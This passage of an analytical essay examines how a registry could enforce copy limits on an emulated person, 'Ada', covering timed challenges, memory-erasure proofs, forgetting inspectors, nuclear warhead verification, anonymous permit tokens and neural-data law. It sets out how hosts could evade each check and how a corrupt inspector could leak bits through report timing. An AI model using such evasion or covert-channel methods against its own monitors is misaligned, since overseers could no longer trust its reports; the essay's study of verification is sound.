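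An emulated person is unusually easy to hide from such tests because her host can pause her without her noticing. If each accelerator holds 183 gigabytes and can move 50 gigabytes a second, the host could move her data off the accelerators in under four seconds and restore it afterwards. To leave no room for her, the puzzles would have to fill every machine at once, which would mean pausing the registered instances too.

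A *proof of secure erasure* goes further by making a computer overwrite its memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a moment when the device's entire writable memory matches data that the verifier holds. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, give a simple version:

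1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory.
2. The device stores it, which leaves no room for anything else.
3. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and times each answer.

A host that kept 1% of the memory for something else would be missing 1% of the blocks, and 300 questions would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Filling the example site this way would take 1.8 petabytes of random data. Bursuc and colleagues also have a version in which the verifier sends a short seed and the device calculates the blocks from it, using a formula that makes missing blocks slow to recalculate.

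The time limit is meant to stop the device from getting its answers from another computer. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all software-based protocols up to 2019 assumed that the device was cut off from outside help. Bursuc and colleagues require only that any helper be far away. No signal travels faster than 300 metres per microsecond, so a helper must be within 1.5 kilometres to receive a question and return an answer in ten microseconds. Assuming that helpers are far away may be reasonable for the cheap household devices they had in mind, but in a data centre the helper could be in the next rack, so the verifier would have to test every machine in the building together.

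Erasure is the most private of these methods, because the verifier gets back only its own random data. But it works only on machines that are supposed to be idle, and Ada's encrypted file could survive on a disk elsewhere. To keep her from returning, idle machines would have to stay full of random data, and the verifier would have to check them at unpredictable times.

| Method | What the registry learns | How a host could still hide Ada |
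| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for every large job | Who runs what, and when | Declare her as another program |
| Re-running a sample | The sampled jobs in full | Log her as a forecast that nobody examines |
| Electricity meter | Power use | Save energy on declared work |
| Timed challenges | How fast the machines answer | Pause her during the test |
| Proof of erasure | Nothing about earlier contents | Move her out and restart her later |
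| Inspector with full access | A yes or no | Corrupt the inspector, or use an unknown site |

### The inspector who forgets

Only an inspector with full access could reliably tell a person from a forecast. Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which reports any crime and then forgets the visit, would have that access. They trace the idea to Shulman's 2010 paper and to Hanson's 2016 book.

Shulman designed his inspectors for rival countries. Each country would contribute copies of its own loyal emulations to a joint team, which would work inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. Every member could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. The team would regularly return to a saved version, so that inspectors couldn't carry a country's secrets home. *Whole Brain Emulation and the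 Evolution of Superorganisms* also warns that this degree of observation could support a permanent totalitarian state.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a more recent version of the idea, in which an AI agent could one day represent the verifier of a computing job, with strong guarantees that the agent would pass on only its main conclusion.

**How much a yes or no gives away.** An answer of yes or no carries at most one bit of information. If the chance of a yes is *p*, it carries on average

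−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. If one site in a thousand hides a copy, that comes to about 0.011 bits, so an honest host gives away almost nothing by passing.

This limits how much information the registry gets, but not how sensitive it is. "Does Ada support the opposition?" also has a one-bit answer. The information also adds up over repeated questions. A registry that could choose its own questions would need at most 14 to find a four-digit code in Ada's memory, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. At one question an hour, it would get 8,760 bits in a year, enough for about a page of text.

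The inspector's public code therefore has to fix the question. An honest inspector that always asks whether the machine holds an unlicensed mind reveals little by reporting the answer. The code has to fix the timing too, because a corrupt inspector that could report at any minute of the hour could send nearly six extra bits per report through its choice of minute. Shulman's short messages make hidden codes harder to use but can't eliminate them, because two conspirators can agree in advance on what a single "yes" means.

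Publishing the inspector's source code lets everyone study it, but Ada also has to know that the program entering her host's machine is the published one. She again has to rely on attestation, which has the weaknesses already described. The inspector would also need keys to every enclave it visits, and anyone who stole those keys or impersonated the inspector could read Ada.

Even the genuine code might contain a trap. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AIs that two rivals build together to enforce an agreement. Building the AI jointly is unsafe if one side can't detect a flaw that the other has planted. They suggest that the less skilled side design it and the more skilled side inspect it. Ada's representatives could likewise design the inspector and the registry could check it. But if the inspector is an emulated mind, reading its code reveals little about its loyalties.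 Shulman's mixed teams are probably a better safeguard, since they could include Ada's own representative.

The inspectors' lineages would also need an exemption from the copy limit. Visiting every data centre each hour would require a great many short-lived copies of a few trusted minds, which is close to what Shulman calls a superorganism. He imagines a ruling group of copies large enough to assign one to every other resident. He thought superorganisms could help rivals cooperate, but could also override human values. The exempt lineages would be the ones with access to everyone else.

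Bostrom and Shulman promise that no legitimately private information would leak "to the outside world". That standard is reasonable for trade secrets, but Ada still loses mental privacy when the inspector reads her. Their paper gives this objection some support. It says that an AI able to infer someone's inner thoughts from public behaviour might conceivably violate privacy "merely by thinking".

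The inspector could intrude less if it were a narrow program that looked only for signs of an emulator, such as how it arranges data in memory. Such a program would also be much easier to check than a mind. But once its rules were public, a host could rearrange Ada to evade them. The more an inspector needs to understand to resist such tricks, the closer it comes to reading her thoughts.

### Inspecting nuclear warheads

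The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, where inspectors need to be confident that an object is a genuine warhead without learning how it works. Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided this problem by limiting deployed weapons, which inspectors can count by checking missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering warheads in storage couldn't use this method.

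One answer is an *information barrier*, a device that measures a warhead's radiation in full but shows only a green or red light. Like the forgetting inspector, it collects everything but is meant to reveal only one bit. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe two requirements that are hard to meet together. The host country has to be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that its measurements are genuine, even though the host will probably keep it between visits.

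The alternative is to avoid collecting the secret. Glaser and colleagues explain this with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts. If both buckets held 412 marbles and both bags held 7, he finds 419 in each. He learns that the bags match but can't work out the 7, because he never knew the 412. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been only a one-in-ten chance that Bob left it unchecked.

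*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies this to neutrons. The host preloads detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine reference warhead would produce. If the reference would add 300 counts at some point and the agreed total is 1,200, the host preloads 900 there. Inspectors then fire neutrons through the warhead under test. If it matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,200, as if nothing had been there.

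A host might preload the negative of a fake, so the inspectors randomly choose which detectors to use on the reference and which on the object under test. Glaser's slides (2015) give the resulting confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. A matching pattern gave the expected flat result. They also tested four fakes and clearly detected three. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and the difference was so small that about 1.3% of honest tests would show one as large by chance. They used no nuclear material and viewed the objects from a single angle.

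Other researchers have used neutron energies that particular isotopes absorb. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, simulated this method, and *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with it. Inspectors could learn at most upper limits on the object's mass and isotopes, and a filter containing one or two kilograms of plutonium would make those limits too loose to be useful. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the best procedure as not fully worked out after decades of research.

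These experiments show that people can compare secret objects without recording the secret, but the method would work poorly for Ada because it needs a fixed reference and she changes constantly. The secrecy also holds only if the host follows the procedure. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent, since a state that cheats may expose its own warhead design, but a host that cheated would risk exposing Ada's secrets rather than its own.

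Comparing warheads also doesn't help inspectors find those that a state keeps back. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) write that a limit would require each state to declare its stock and inspectors to confirm that the declaration was correct and complete. Most states are reluctant to make such a declaration. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) propose that a state commit to a full list at the start and reveal it in stages as inspections and diplomacy advance, using North Korea as their example. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) add a "Warhead Passport" that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track each weapon. As with Ada's logs, the cryptography can keep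 a state from changing its list but can't reveal warheads that the state left off it.

Random inspection can help find unregistered copies. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could limit its missiles by showing satellites empty silos chosen with the help of a public random number generator. If a state declared 100 silos empty but kept missiles in five, opening 20 at random would have a 68% chance of exposing at least one.

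This works because a missile can't easily leave its silo unseen between the draw and the satellite's next pass. But if Ada fills the memory of 20 accelerators, she could move elsewhere over a 100-gigabit connection in about five minutes, and the inspectors would find a machine that really was empty. Dismantling a warhead also reduces the stock by one, while deleting an instance achieves little if the file survives. Overlooking a file is a bigger error than overlooking a warhead, because one file can be used to start any number of people.

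The chips are a better counterpart to warheads, because nobody can copy them over a network. Few companies make AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking them from the factory rather than hoping to discover secret data centres. They also suggest restricting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, to prevent several sites from training a model together. The same restriction could keep minds from moving. At one megabit a second, Ada could still hold a conversation, but sending out a file of her size would take about 11 months. A host with access to the machines might still carry the file out on a disk.

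Tracking would have to be extremely thorough. Twenty accelerators fit in three ordinary eight-GPU servers and draw about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers, so a hidden copy of Ada would be hard to spot in satellite images or electricity bills. Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, but say their value depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A hidden copy might need none, since one person could look after three servers.

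## Acting on a breach and protecting the person counted

The timing, origin and frequency of permit requests from Ada's instances can reveal a good deal about her, even if the registry never reads a thought. A nightly gap in one instance's requests shows when she rests. The network address behind a request points to her host, and so to the country whose police could reach her. A fall from five instances to one might mean she has run out of money. If the law capped subjective hours and her hosts reported them openly, a sudden rise in speed would suggest she was rushing to finish something.

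Camenisch and colleagues do not address this kind of problem. Their tokens hide who sent a message, but its contents may still breach someone's privacy, as the researchers note in a footnote.

Ada could hide her waking hours and her number of running instances by having all five slots request a permit every hour, whether or not anyone is running in them. The emulator would need her dispensers for this, but not her mind. A shared relay would help hide her location from the registry. Her hosts would still know, because they can watch their own machines start and stop.

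### Why noise suits totals but not individuals

Statisticians often protect people by adding a random number, called noise, to a figure before they publish it. A common choice is Laplace noise, which usually makes a small error and rarely a large one. If its scale is *b*, the chance that it raises a figure by more than *x* is

½*e*^(−*x*/*b*).

Suppose the registry sees only a noisy count for Ada and treats any reading above 5.5 as a breach. With a noise scale of 1, a true count of 5 gives such a reading with probability ½*e*^(−0.5), or about 30%, so the registry would falsely accuse Ada about seven times a day. It would also miss a sixth instance in about 30% of its checks, because a true count of 6 is equally likely to give a reading below 5.5.

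| Scale of the noise | Chance of accusing Ada when she runs five | How much likelier a reading can be with six instances than with five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | Up to 22,000 times |
| 0.5 | 18% | Up to 7.4 times |
| 1 | 30% | Up to 2.7 times |
| 5 | 45% | Up to 1.2 times |

Even at a scale of 0.1, hourly checks would produce about 30 false accusations a year, and a single reading would nearly always reveal the exact count.

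Raising the threshold doesn't help much. With noise of scale 1, the registry would have to ignore every reading below about 18 to accuse an honest Ada in only one check in a million. She could then run 18 instances and usually pass. Averaging a week's hourly readings would distinguish five instances from six, because the mean would usually fall within about 0.2 of the true count. But then the registry would know her exact count, and the noise would have protected her for only a few days. The registry has to detect a single extra instance, which is the same difference the noise has to hide to protect people.

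If ten million lineages had 40 million running instances between them, adding noise of scale 5 to the published total would obscure whether Ada's whole lineage existed. The published figure would be within 15 of the true one 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for economists. The government should publish such totals only occasionally, since readers could average frequent ones to remove the noise. For checking Ada's own limit of five, a count proof works better because it shows without error that she is within the limit and hides her exact number.

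### When a token appears twice

Suppose at 14:20 the registry receives a serial number it has already accepted that hour. Under the 2006 scheme, the registry can use the repeat to find Ada's public key, but it can't tell from the repeat whether Ada, her host, a thief or a crash caused it.

Camenisch and colleagues describe extensions that let the registry prove the repeat to a court. In one, the identity tag hides a secret value instead of Ada's public key. A repeat reveals the secret, and anyone can check that it matches her key. The registry couldn't have made up the secret, so it can't frame someone who never repeated a token. A stronger version keeps the proofs from both tokens so anyone can check which token appeared twice.

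This protects Ada from false evidence, but not from a host who makes her break the rule. The definition of the stronger guarantee allows an attacker to reset a user's device until it repeats tokens. The attacker still can't produce evidence about a token that was never repeated, but the repeats he causes are real and count against the user. A court should therefore look at the host's machines first.

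A further extension, *tracing*, would make such a trick much more damaging. When Ada obtains a dispenser, she gives the registry its secret seed, encrypted under her own key, with a proof that she encrypted the right seed. The registry can't decrypt it unless she repeats a token. If she does, the registry can also use the secret this reveals to decrypt the seeds of all her dispensers and calculate every serial number she has used or will use.

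If everyone deletes the hourly lists, the old numbers match nothing. But if the registry publishes the lists to show that it omits nobody, anyone who saved them could use the seeds to reconstruct years of Ada's activity. A hostile host could cause this by cloning her once.

Tracing might occasionally help find a kidnapped instance that is still using its dispenser, but that hardly seems worth the risk. It would be better to give each dispenser its own key, linked to one instance's certificate, so that a repeat would identify only that instance and leave the other four anonymous. This is an inference from how the scheme works, not a proposal by Camenisch and colleagues.

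### Forgiving accidents

They do propose a way to forgive occasional repeats. A user may have up to *m* accidents in a set period, such as a year. The registry detects every one, but it can identify her only after accident *m* + 1.

Each token now carries an extra tag that hides a pseudonym, which stays the same all year. One accident reveals the pseudonym, so the registry can link a person's accidents without knowing who she is. If *m* is 3, the identity tag now hides her key behind four masks, three that stay the same all year and one that belongs to that slot and hour. Each accident gives the registry two equations and only one new unknown, the mask for that slot and hour.

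| Accidents in the year | Equations | Unknown values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

After the fourth accident there are as many equations as unknowns, and the registry can almost certainly solve for her key.

A cheat could have three accidents in late December and three more in January. To stop this, Camenisch and colleagues describe a rolling-window version in which each token carries a separate set of tags for every window it falls into. With hourly tokens, a one-day window needs 24 sets per token, and a one-year window would need 8,760.

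The allowance also applies to each dispenser, so Ada's five dispensers would permit 15 accidents a year in total. If the registry granted a permit for each one, a host could use the accidents to gain 15 extra instance-hours. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 625 days in that time. This might be acceptable if the limit exists to protect wages, but it would be far too generous if the limit is meant to stop interrogators. The daily allowance of start tokens is a safer way to handle crashes, because it requires no repeats.

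### Making hosts sign

The 2006 scheme doesn't identify the host behind a repeated serial number, but a registry could do so by requiring each licensed host to sign every token it forwards. The signatures would then show which host forwarded each of the two tokens. If both came from the same host, it would have to produce evidence of a crash. If they came from different hosts, one of them probably has a file it shouldn't have.

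If signatures were open, the registry would learn every hour where each token came from. The host could instead encrypt his signature so that only a group of trustees can open it, and only after a repeat. He would attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains a licensed host's signature, much as Ada proves that she encrypted the right seed.

The signatures still wouldn't show whether Ada had asked for the sixth instance. The law could hold the host responsible either way, since he controls the machine and sells the extra labour. Punishing Ada's instances might achieve little anyway. Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group don't fear personal punishment, and suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its members.

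### Which instance should stop?

If the registry grants the permit to whoever asks first, a clone can displace the Ada who has held that slot for years. Requiring the newer instance to stop seems fairer, but two instances started from one saved file have the same certificate and memories, so each would sincerely say that she is the licensed Ada. A signed log of starts might show which instance is newer, but she did nothing wrong by being started later.

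Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. By that principle, an illegal copy matters as much as a licensed one. They accept that the law may treat illegal copies differently, and suggest limiting the political power of those that are mass-produced so that nobody gains from making them. This is a much milder measure than killing the copies.

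Bradley and Saad (2025) make the case against deletion in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company that creates an emulated mind called Emma and routinely deletes copies of her while making her safe. They argue that destroying a person typically wrongs them seriously unless there is an excuse such as self-defence, and that the company can hardly plead self-defence against a danger it created. Their example concerns safety testing, but the argument seems to apply even more strongly to a surplus Ada, who threatens nobody and didn't choose to exist. They also argue that being generous to one person can't make up for wronging another, so compensating the surviving Adas would not repair the wrong to a deleted one.

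Deleting a copy of Ada that is only a minute old loses a minute of memories, and Ada might regard that as no worse than forgetting a minute. Hanson expects emulations to agree to short lives before those lives begin. However, an instance that a host started illegally may never have agreed to anything, and after a year apart she has a life that no other instance can continue.

Pausing Ada postpones this question. Bostrom and Shulman compare becoming an emulation to waking from a coma, and think that moving a mind from one computer to another can preserve what matters in survival. On that view, a paused Ada who later resumes has survived. They also recommend saving the final state of today's most advanced AIs, and think it reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running them on storage. For an Ada who needs 550 GPUs, this would be the cost of about half a GPU.

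But a pause with no end date may be little better than deletion. A Gizmodo article on Anders Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation raises the question of whether an emulated person has a right to live in real time, so that she can take part in the society around her. If Ada resumed after 20 years, she would find her friends old or dead. Her file could also be stolen while she was paused.

The six Adas could instead take turns. Five slots provide 120 instance-hours a day, so each of the six could run for 20 hours and pause for four. The count would never exceed five, and the host would gain no labour from his crime. Voting would still need a separate rule, since there would be six people. Taking turns would fail if a host had made a thousand copies, because each of the 1,005 Adas would get only one hour about every eight days. Most of them would have to wait in storage until they were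 given legal places of their own, preferably at the host's expense.

### Who may look inside a sealed mind

Counting the sixth instance doesn't show how her host treated her. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill a digital mind inside a computer without anyone else seeing. They suggest that society may need an equivalent of child protective services. Such services would have to see inside private machines, but Christiano wants the person herself to be able to shut everyone out.

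The two aims overlap more than they seem to, because the occupant of Christiano's virtual home could escape much abuse by leaving any outside environment that hurt her, or by pausing herself, even permanently. But the seal could also hide abuse. A host could build a prison, put a copy of Ada in it and obfuscate the two together, and nobody outside could distinguish it from a comfortable home. The occupant might also abuse others. Christiano wants her to have private computers inside the home, and Bostrom and Shulman worry about minds that create other minds within their own thoughts and mistreat them.

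One partial solution is to check the home instead of the person. If the home were a public program, a chip could attest to it as it does to the emulator. Without anyone reading Ada, that would show that she had an exit and a pause button, and that the home could not run other minds on its private computers. It would not show that she was in a fit state to use the exit or the pause button, since a host might have edited her before she moved in.

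Some cases would therefore still require outside access. The methods below are standard for protecting other kinds of data, but applying them to minds is an inference.

*Split keys* would prevent any one official from opening Ada's file alone. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. Ada picks a random slope, say 17, and gives each trustee a different point on the line 42 + 17*x*, taken modulo 101.

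| Trustee (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 59 | 76 | 93 |

Trustees 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 17, and then subtract 17 from trustee 1's share, 59, to get the key, 42. A single share is consistent with every possible key. The same method can require three trustees out of five if it uses a curve instead of a line.

If each of five trustees independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, three or more would be corrupt in about one case in 860. In a population of a million, each with her own trustees, that would leave about 1,160 people exposed. The key also opens everything at once, so a trustee who wanted to know whether Ada's host tortured her on Tuesday would get her childhood as well, and she could never make it secret again.

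Trustees could require a court order before they combined their shares, and record each use in a public log. This would protect against a curious official, but not against a government that controls its courts. It also works only if the judge has reason to suspect something, and a sealed mind gives little evidence from outside. In most cases a court could order something less intrusive, such as having a welfare officer speak to Ada over an encrypted channel that her host can't hear. The officer would learn only what she chose to say.

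*Consent* is the obvious condition for going further, but it is less reliable for an emulated person than for a human patient. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone may have engineered it. Bradley and Saad make the same point about surveillance. If Emma agreed to constant monitoring after her makers had shaped her mind, her agreement would justify very little. As a safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of edits and veto them. An earlier Ada could similarly judge a later one's consent, though running her would take up a slot.

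If one Ada consents to having her mind read, she also exposes the memories she shares with the other four. Requiring all five to consent would protect those memories, but a host who controlled one instance could then block a rescue of the others.

A *distress signal* would intrude on her least. Each time an instance renewed its token, the emulator would add an encrypted message to a welfare office, saying either "all well" or calling for help and giving the host's location. The message would always be the same length, so the host couldn't tell which it was, and couldn't drop it without losing the permit.

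At 1,000 times human speed, though, an hourly signal could leave Ada waiting 42 subjective days to call for help. A signal every minute would cut this to about 17 hours. If a billion instances were checked hourly and each made one mistaken call per 100,000 checks, the office would get 10,000 false alarms an hour, so it would need a simple first response, such as a private conversation. If Ada's host had edited her to feel content, she would never call. The signal would probably help most people who could still ask for help, but the few who couldn't would have to rely on split keys and courts.

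### The power to refuse a permit

Anyone who can refuse Ada a token can stop her life, because a refusal pauses her within the hour without anyone entering the building. Anonymity partly protects her, because the registry can't tell which request is hers.

The 2006 scheme weakens this protection by letting the registry revoke dispensers by name. Each dispenser contains a unique prime number, which the registry records under the owner's name. To revoke a dispenser, the registry publishes its prime and changes a public value that all dispensers need. Every dispenser except the revoked one can adjust to the new value. A government could therefore silence all five Adas just by publishing five primes.

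Split keys would be more useful here than for opening minds. Five independent bodies could share the power to issue permits, so that any three could grant one and no single body could block it. Revoking a dispenser could require three of the bodies to agree, after a hearing. Sharing the power to issue permits would also protect against breakdowns, because if a single registry issued them all, an outage of more than an hour would pause everyone.

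A grace period would give further protection, but a host could abuse it. If the emulator kept Ada running for 24 hours after losing contact with the registry, a host could cut the cable on purpose, and a clone running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 days before her emulator stopped her. A grace period of a few minutes would keep instances running through most short network faults and give a dishonest host much less time to exploit.

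Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of emulated minds depends more on how institutions are designed than on individual ethics. The power to stop an emulated mind is a good example, because even a registry staffed by kind people would be dangerous if a single office could stop anyone.

### What the law protects today

In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno made an influential case for new human rights to protect the mind, including a right to mental privacy. Lawmakers have since acted on similar ideas, with brain scanners and headsets in mind.

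Chile acted first, with a 2021 constitutional amendment that requires the law to protect "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the amendment, later sued Emotiv, a San Francisco company whose headset records the brain's electrical activity. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino report in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that he complained that Emotiv kept such data for research even after a user closed the account. Emotiv replied that he had consented and that its research data were anonymous. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered the company to erase his data. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the decision was unanimous and the first of its kind.

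The ruling dealt with stored recordings and did not fully settle how the law should treat scores or profiles that software infers from them, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. In 2024 Chile's health agency found that the headset was not a medical device, which put it outside the agency's usual powers. A bill with more detailed rules was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. Some critics think ordinary privacy law could have produced much of the same result. Stanford Law School takes this objection seriously but replies that the amendment gives derived information its own constitutional status.

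UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is addressed to governments, researchers and companies and is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*). Its protections cover neural data and other information that could reveal mental states, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026).

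By mid-2026, Pluribus News had counted five U.S. state laws protecting neural data, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. The states have mostly added neural data to existing consumer privacy laws (Collins, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, 2026). Connecticut, for example, generally prohibits companies from processing neural data unless this is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly agrees (Risk Management Magazine, *State of Mind*, 2026). Bills proposed in Illinois and Vermont in 2026 would also let individuals sue (Cooley, *Your Brain, Their Rules*, 2026).

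The states disagree about what counts as neural data. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* examines how lawmakers can define a category that could in theory include anything that reveals mental activity, and whether mental privacy is really separate from other kinds of privacy. Neural data would be even harder to define for Ada, because everything she does is a computation in a model of a brain.

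The table applies some of these definitions to her. Connecticut's wording comes from Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025), the description of Montana's from Risk Management Magazine, and the limit on Colorado's from Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025). The last column is inference, since no court has considered the question.

| Source of the rule | What it covers | Would it reach Ada? |
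| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecticut | Information from measuring the activity of the central nervous system | Doubtful. A scan of preserved tissue measures structure, and an emulator calculates activity without measuring it |
| Montana | The same, plus the peripheral nerves, but not non-neural information drawn from downstream physical signs | Doubtful for the same reasons, and a host's power readings might fall under the exclusion |
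| Colorado | Neural data used for identification | Perhaps the code that the registry uses to find duplicates, but not the memories a host runs |
| Chile | Brain activity and information derived from it | Possibly, if a court counts a model of a brain as derived from its activity |
| UNESCO | Neural data, and information that could reveal mental states | Probably, including some metadata, but without legal force |

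A wider definition would not be enough. Consumer laws are aimed at companies, so they would probably not restrain a public registry. Data protection law in Chile and Europe, as Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues note, applies only to data that can identify a specific natural person. They suggest protecting data about the brain's lasting structure more strongly than data about passing activity, which would suit an emulation well because its file records the whole structure. But the natural person this file identifies is the human whose brain was scanned. Girardi won the erasure of a company's recordings of his brain. Unless the law recognises the emulated Ada as a person too, the scanned human could claim the file as personal data and ask for the same remedy, which would kill Ada.
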